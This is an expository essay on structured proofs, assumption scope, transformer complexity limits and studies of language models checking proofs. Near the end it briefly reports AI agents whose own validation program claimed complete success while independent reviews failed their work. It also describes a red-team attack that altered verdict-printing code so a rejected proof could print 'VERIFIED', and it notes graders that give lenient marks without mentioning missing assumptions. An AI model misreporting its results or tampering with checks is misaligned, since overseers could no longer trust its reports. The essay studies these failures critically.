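Lamport wants authors to number every step, state their assumptions and name their premises. His main example is Spivak's proof that a function f is increasing on an interval I if its derivative f′ is positive there. In condensed form, Lamport's version is:

```
step                                       justification
1  It suffices to assume                   definition of "increasing"
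      1.1  a and b are in I
      1.2  a < b
   and prove f(b) > f(a).
2  For some x between a and b,             1.1, 1.2, f is differentiable,
   f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).          Mean Value Theorem
3  f′ is positive between a and b.         1.1, hypothesis
4  (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0.              2, 3
5  Q.E.D.                                  1, 1.2, 4
```

Spivak's proof begins "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." Lamport objects that such points may not exist, since Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point. This is a problem only if "let" means choosing two particular points, because introducing arbitrary points doesn't require any to exist. Step 1 removes this ambiguity. Lamport concedes that a mathematician would see that the points are arbitrary after reading the whole proof, but a beginner may not.

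If a step needs more detail, the author can give it a numbered proof of its own. Step 2, for example, also requires f to be continuous. Spivak's book proves 36 pages earlier that differentiable functions are continuous, but his proof here doesn't mention that fact. Lamport noticed the omission only when he asked why the theorem applied.

The numbers also show which earlier steps a proof may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 may cite only steps 3.3.1 to 3.3.3 at its own level, 3.1 and 3.2 one level up, and 1 and 2 at the top level. Citing step 2.4.1 would be wrong if step 2 or 2.4 had introduced an assumption for its own proof. Lamport forbids the citation even when there is no such assumption, because it makes the proof harder to read.

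### What Lamport claims and what mathematicians object

Lamport claims that structured proofs are easier to read and make errors easier to avoid. From 1991 to 2011 he used them for almost every proof he published that was longer than about ten lines. He says he rediscovered an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem only by writing a structured proof of it. A mathematician who tried to repeat this missed the error at first and found it only when typing up the proof for Lamport, so the format evidently doesn't replace careful checking.

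*Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022) bases its case for change on evidence that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. In his 2011 paper, Lamport made a similar but vaguer claim and called the evidence anecdotal. Even if the one-third figure is right, it doesn't show how many of these errors a different proof format would have prevented. Lamport's evidence for that is mostly his own experience.

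Lamport reports three common objections: structured proofs are too complicated, they don't explain why a proof works, and a proof should be great literature. He dismisses them as emotional. A referee of one of his papers complained more specifically that the proofs were tedious and didn't separate routine manipulations from surprising steps. Lamport partly agrees, and now recommends putting a short sketch of the main idea before a proof. Another referee found the structure very helpful, and thought it might be the only way to make long, detailed proofs readable.

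These reactions are compatible, because someone who wants to learn a technique needs less detail than someone who has to confirm every step. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's short proof took up only about 40% more vertical space, and a reader can skip the justifications.

Few mathematicians seem to have changed their habits. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that his audience listened more calmly than 20 years earlier but still wasn't ready to try the method. When he gave the talk again in 2017, The Aperiodical's *HLF Blogs Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* (2017) reported that the mathematician Michael Atiyah was "not quite so sure".

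### A procedure for checking prose

A reader can recover much of this structure with notes in the margin:

1. Write down the theorem's hypotheses and any standing assumptions from the chapter.
2. Add each new assumption or name to the list. If the author chose a number after others, record what it may depend on, for example by writing N(x, ε) instead of N.
3. For every claim, find the premises. With "hence" or "so", try the previous sentence first, then earlier ones that are still in scope, then known results.
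4. When a case or supposition ends, cross off everything it introduced, and confirm that the conclusion doesn't use any of those names.
5. Before accepting "since x was arbitrary", check that no assumption still on the list restricts x, and that no chosen number left in the conclusion depends on it.
6. At the end, check that only the hypotheses and standing assumptions remain.

In the sum theorem, step 2 replaces N with N(x, ε). The new notation shows that sentence 4 uses N(x, ε) at y, where the proof needs N(y, ε).

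Several signs suggest that an assumption has leaked out of its case:

- A letter from one case appears after the cases have ended. If a proof writes even numbers as 2k and odd numbers as 2k+1, a later claim about k has no clear meaning.
- A later argument cites a result from inside a proof by contradiction. Sentence 5 of the √2 proof, "a is even", is no use once the proof is over.
- The final statement fails for a value that belongs to another case. For instance, a proof may assume a ≠ 0, divide by a, and conclude that ax = b always has exactly one solution. With a = 0 and b = 1 there is none.

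## Giving proof checking to a language model

Checking a prose proof line by line takes a careful reader a long time. An automatic checker would help referees, and AI developers could use it to grade the proofs their models write during training. Language models can read proofs in any notation, but a model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at judging them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) notes that Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs.

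### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer has a fixed number of layers. For every token, each layer computes a weighted average of information from the other tokens (attention), then transforms the result with a small network. A layer handles all tokens at the same time, so a longer text needs more computation but no more layers.

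That makes a transformer much like a circuit of fixed depth. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a version of this for transformers that read n tokens and answer immediately. They assumed that every number in the network has O(log n) bits, enough to point to any position in the text, and that the small networks need only memory proportional to their input. Under these assumptions, polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with counting gates can simulate the transformer, so it can solve only problems in TC0. They suspect that any architecture that runs equally well in parallel has similar limits.

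*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that an even simpler procedure can generate the circuits, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical. Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if enough blank tokens follow the input. The blank tokens give the network room for intermediate results.

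Real models usually round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, however long the text is, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes. This fixed precision lowers the limit on what they can compute. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), fixed-depth transformers with blank tokens and enough width solve exactly the problems in AC0 if the precision is fixed, and those in TC0 if it grows with the input.

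### Which checks fall within the limit

The table combines the TC0 limit with the cost of each checking job. "Yes" assumes growing precision and enough blank tokens.

| Job | Difficulty | Possible in one pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up cited lines and compare formulas | TC0, or AC0 for clauses | yes |
| Check nested scope | TC0, or AC0 if lines state their depth | yes |
| Follow reordered goals | NC1-complete | only if TC0 = NC1 |
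| Trace assumptions through shared subproofs | NL-complete | only if TC0 = NL |
| Find unnamed premises by unit propagation | P-complete | only if TC0 = P |

Merrill and Sabharwal give Horn-clause satisfiability as an example of a problem their transformers can't solve if TC0 and P differ. The problem is to decide whether clauses with at most one unnegated literal each can all be true at once. It is closely related to RUP checking, because unit propagation, the procedure behind an RUP check, solves it.

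Models with fixed precision can't check arbitrarily deep scope in one pass from opening and closing marks alone, because that task is outside AC0. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Writing the depth on every line brings the task into AC0.

### Why the limit predicts little about real models

The theorem covers inputs of growing length and doesn't establish anything about a particular length. For example, combining a million goal rearrangements in pairs takes 20 rounds. If a transformer needed two layers per round, 40 layers would be enough, and many large models have more. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* therefore lets depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which it describes as closer to practice.

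The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A model can therefore fail at a task that is well within TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can fill in information that the proof left out, such as the order of the goals after each command, the open assumptions at each line of a shared subproof, or the values that unit propagation forces.

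A transformer can in principle run any polynomial-time checker if it has polynomially many written steps and growing precision. It can write out the short record of the checker's run described earlier, because each new entry only requires looking up the last step that wrote to the current position. But a few written steps aren't always enough. With fixed precision, even O(log n) of them leave a transformer within AC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

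Long written work also uses many tokens and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The dependency sets for the earlier proof with 10,000 lines and 1,000 assumptions have about nine million entries, so a model would have to write at least that many tokens. If a model writes each of 1,000 states correctly with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of writing them all correctly.

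### Does it help to name the premises?

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-3.5. In their format, Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in a question and then writes numbered reasoning steps, each citing the facts and earlier steps it uses by number. When the model verifies a step, its prompt contains only that step and the premises cited there.

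Ling and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 valid chains of reasoning and 50 with mistakes from each of six datasets. When it judged ordinary chains as a whole, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 52%. With Natural Program, it accepted 85% of the valid ones and caught 54% of the faulty ones, for an average of 69%.

The two sets of chains had different formats, so line references may not explain the whole difference. A second test kept the format and the step-by-step checking but showed the model every earlier statement, and accuracy was 57%. Hiding the irrelevant statements thus added 12 points, but it helped only when the prompt included a sample verification. Without one, accuracy was 53%.

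The method also catches incomplete references. The checker rejected a step that correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but cited only the difference of 0.35, not the March figure of 0.81.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the author name the premises. A model first identifies which earlier steps each step needs, then checks the step against those alone. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points on four sets of maths problems, compared with showing it all the earlier steps. The error labels came from another model, o1-preview, and two of the researchers disagreed with five of the 71 labels they inspected.

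The largest gain was on steps that are correct in themselves but use a wrong premise. On grade-school problems with wrong final answers, GPT-4o recognized 13% of these steps when it was given the full text and 45% when it was given the premises it had found. Much of this improvement comes from an ordinary graph search, which starts from the steps the model marked as faulty and follows the premise links to find the steps that depend on them.

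Narrowing the context can also make a model more likely to reject correct work. On competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 99% to 92%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 91% to 51%, which made its overall accuracy lower than with the full text.

### Splitting a proof into self-contained modules

Barkallah and colleagues apply the idea to whole mathematical proofs. A model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short argument. One graph records which modules use which others and may not contain loops. A separate tree records which modules inherit assumptions, such as "in this section, let S be a vector space", from a larger module. The checker gives a model one module at a time, together with all the premises that module inherits and the statements of any modules it uses.

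This is very close to a proof with self-contained lines. A longer proof needs more checks, but the text needed for each check doesn't grow if the modules stay short, use few other modules and inherit from only a few levels.

In one example, an early result is that a set cannot contain both d and −d. This is used in a later lemma as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The model caught the mistake once both statements were in the same module.

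Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with giving the original proof to the same model:

- On 200 AI-written competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the faulty steps either way after eight runs. The modular version raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.
- On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later disclosed, the modular version found more of the errors, but both methods still missed roughly 40%.
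- On 16 research-level AI proofs with 24 errors identified by referees, a single run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without, with similar precision. That is a difference of only about three errors.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of stating premises, because the rewriting changes the whole proof. Reading the rewritten proof in one pass, rather than module by module, already worked better than reading the original. The rewriting can also introduce or remove errors, so an optional extra step compares the new version with the old one.

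### Proofs with temporary assumptions

The word problems in the earlier studies rarely need a temporary assumption, and formats for model reasoning don't always allow one. In *VeryTrace* (2026), for instance, each step has a type, and an ASSUME step is used to declare a premise from the given context, not to suppose something and withdraw it later.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) directly tests how well models handle temporary assumptions. The proofs are written in a small natural-deduction language in which `assume A { … }` opens a subproof and the closing brace ends it. Each step names its rule and premises and usually states its result. The models had to judge whether each of 300 proofs was correct and find the first error in each of the faulty ones, which made up half the set. Most proofs had fewer than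 50 lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 94%, and GPT-4o scored 23%.

A harder set has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with 215 subproofs on average and a typical nesting depth of five or six. Nine of the proofs contain one error each. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried only the four strongest models they had:

| Model | Verdict and error correct | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
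| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 48% |

Answering "correct" every time would be right for 82% of the proofs. The models therefore rejected many valid proofs. The complexity limit doesn't explain this result, because the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, and checking scope and checking stated steps are both within TC0.

The long proofs are both longer and more deeply nested than the short ones, so nesting may not explain the difference in scores. Arkoudas and Batzoglou leave a separate analysis of nesting to future work. With only 50 proofs, each score is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. Newer models may do better.

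Individual answers show more specific problems. GPT-4.1 rejected a step from A to "B or A" because B didn't hold in that subproof, although the rule needs only A. Later in its explanation, it contradicted its own verdict by concluding that the whole proof was correct. GPT-5 objected to a malformed assumption in one proof but accepted the same kind of assumption in another.

Models also make mistakes with cases when they write proofs. In one problem, GPT-5 tried to derive A from "not C, or A". The second case is trivial, but in the first case it asserted A, which doesn't follow from "not C". The formal checker rejected the proof because A was not available in that case.

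Tactic scripts can go wrong because they do not show the proof state, which is the set of goals that remain after each command. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes scripts in which Gemini 3 Pro split a statement into three parts and wrote a proof for each. Rocq had already solved two of the parts automatically, so only one goal remained and the script no longer matched the proof state. A model given the goals after each command would not have to predict them.

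### Missing assumptions and lenient grades

A grader can notice a missing assumption and still give the proof a good mark. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares model graders with human experts on university-level proofs, describes graders that find a fatal flaw but award generous partial credit. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to a proof that lacked a necessary connectivity assumption and didn't mention that the assumption was missing.

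*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) similarly finds that models add up points for separate parts of a solution, even if an early mistake makes the later parts meaningless. In one solution, a student applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching two groups, to an incorrectly defined graph. Asking the model several times and taking a vote doesn't help in such cases because its grades cluster around the same wrong value. A formal checker avoids the problem by rejecting the proof as soon as one necessary step fails.

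A proof by cases needs a separate check that the cases cover every possibility. Suppose a proof claims that x² > 0 for every real number x and treats the cases x > 0 and x < 0. The reasoning in both cases is correct, but the proof omits x = 0, where the claim is false. *Grading the Graders* (2026) warns that even a formal step checker can miss such a gap. In a system called Safe, the checker verifies every step, but a language model writes the statements that determine which cases the proof has to cover, and nothing checks those statements.

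Current error categories make it hard to tell how often proofs use assumptions outside their subproofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) has one category for missing cases or side conditions and another, "unjustified assumption", for claims that the preceding steps don't support. None of its six mathematical categories is specifically for using a temporary assumption after it has been withdrawn.

### An experiment on dependency sets

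We found no study that gives models the same proofs with and without dependency sets. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because a program can generate the proofs and all their versions:

1. Generate valid proofs of, say, 100 and 800 lines, with shallow and deep nesting at each length. This separates the two factors that vary together in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests.
2. Insert one error into half of them. Some errors should involve assumptions, such as citing a closed subproof or generalizing over a restricted variable. Others should be ordinary mistakes, such as a misapplied modus ponens.
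3. Write each proof with subproof marks only, with depths added, and with dependency sets added. A fourth version should have irrelevant labels of the same length as the sets, to control for the extra text.
4. Show each version to the same model, once as a whole and once line by line with only the cited lines. Keep the limit on written reasoning the same.

If a program recomputes the assumption sets after someone inserts a scope error into a proof, the faulty step may become valid, and the only sign of the error is an extra assumption in the last line's set. To test local checking, the proof should keep the sets that its supposed author would have written, so that the faulty line has a visibly wrong set.

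If dependency sets help because they make context explicit, they should mainly improve the detection of assumption errors, especially in deeply nested proofs. An equal improvement on modus ponens errors would suggest another cause. The experiment should also report false alarms separately, because narrower context made some models reject more correct solutions. It would need about 290 faulty proofs per version to reliably detect a rise in the detection rate from 70% to 80%, if the samples were independent. Using the same proofs in every version would probably reduce that number.

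### Letting the model write the checker

A model can check a formal proof by writing a program to check the steps instead of judging them itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou considered this infeasible during a single reasoning task, because the model would have to design and debug the whole program in one attempt. Agents that can run and test code over a longer period don't have that restriction.

Philipp tested this approach in November 2026 with a system in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decides what each checker should guarantee and reviews the specification. The agents then write a definition of valid proofs in Isabelle, prove that a checker accepts only correct results, and generate a reference program. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. The agents that implement a checker are not allowed to change its specification.

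Verus relies on the SMT solver z3, so an error in z3 could make a faulty checker look correct. To guard against this, the agents extended z3 to write proofs of its answers and built checkers for those proofs. They checked all 3,726 queries from 20 programs, three of which were the fast checkers. This took 22 minutes, about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. The other 17 programs were small examples from the project, so the result doesn't show how well the method covers other people's code.

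The agents' own tests were much less reliable than the finished checkers. The definition for one translation step failed four of six independent reviews before it was final, although the agents' validation program had reported complete success each time. In a separate test with deliberate attacks, the verified SAT checker rejected every false proof, but Philipp found six gaps in the surrounding safeguards. One attack changed the code that prints the verdict, so a checker could reject a proof and still print "VERIFIED". Philipp fixed the gaps, but people still have to trust the specifications, the programs that read the input, several compilers and Isabelle's kernel.

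A checker can also verify a valid proof of the wrong problem. SMT scripts use `push` to open a scope and `pop` to close it and withdraw the statements inside:

```
(declare-const p Bool)
(push 1)
(assert p)
(assert (not p))
(pop 1)
(check-sat)
```

After `pop`, no contradiction is left, so the right answer is "satisfiable". A new solver called Sundance ignored these commands and treated all the statements as permanent. For a script whose only contradiction was in a closed scope, it answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a valid proof, which Philipp's SAT checker accepted. This is the same mistake as citing a line from a closed subproof, but it happened before the proof began. Philipp's SMT checkers prevent it by reading the original script themselves and accepting only statements that are still in force.

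A model still has to translate a prose proof before a program can check it. *ProofFlow* (2025) has a model identify the premises of each step and restate the step so that it makes sense on its own, then translates it into Lean. Lean can check the resulting proof, but someone has to confirm that the translation keeps the original assumptions and covers all the cases.
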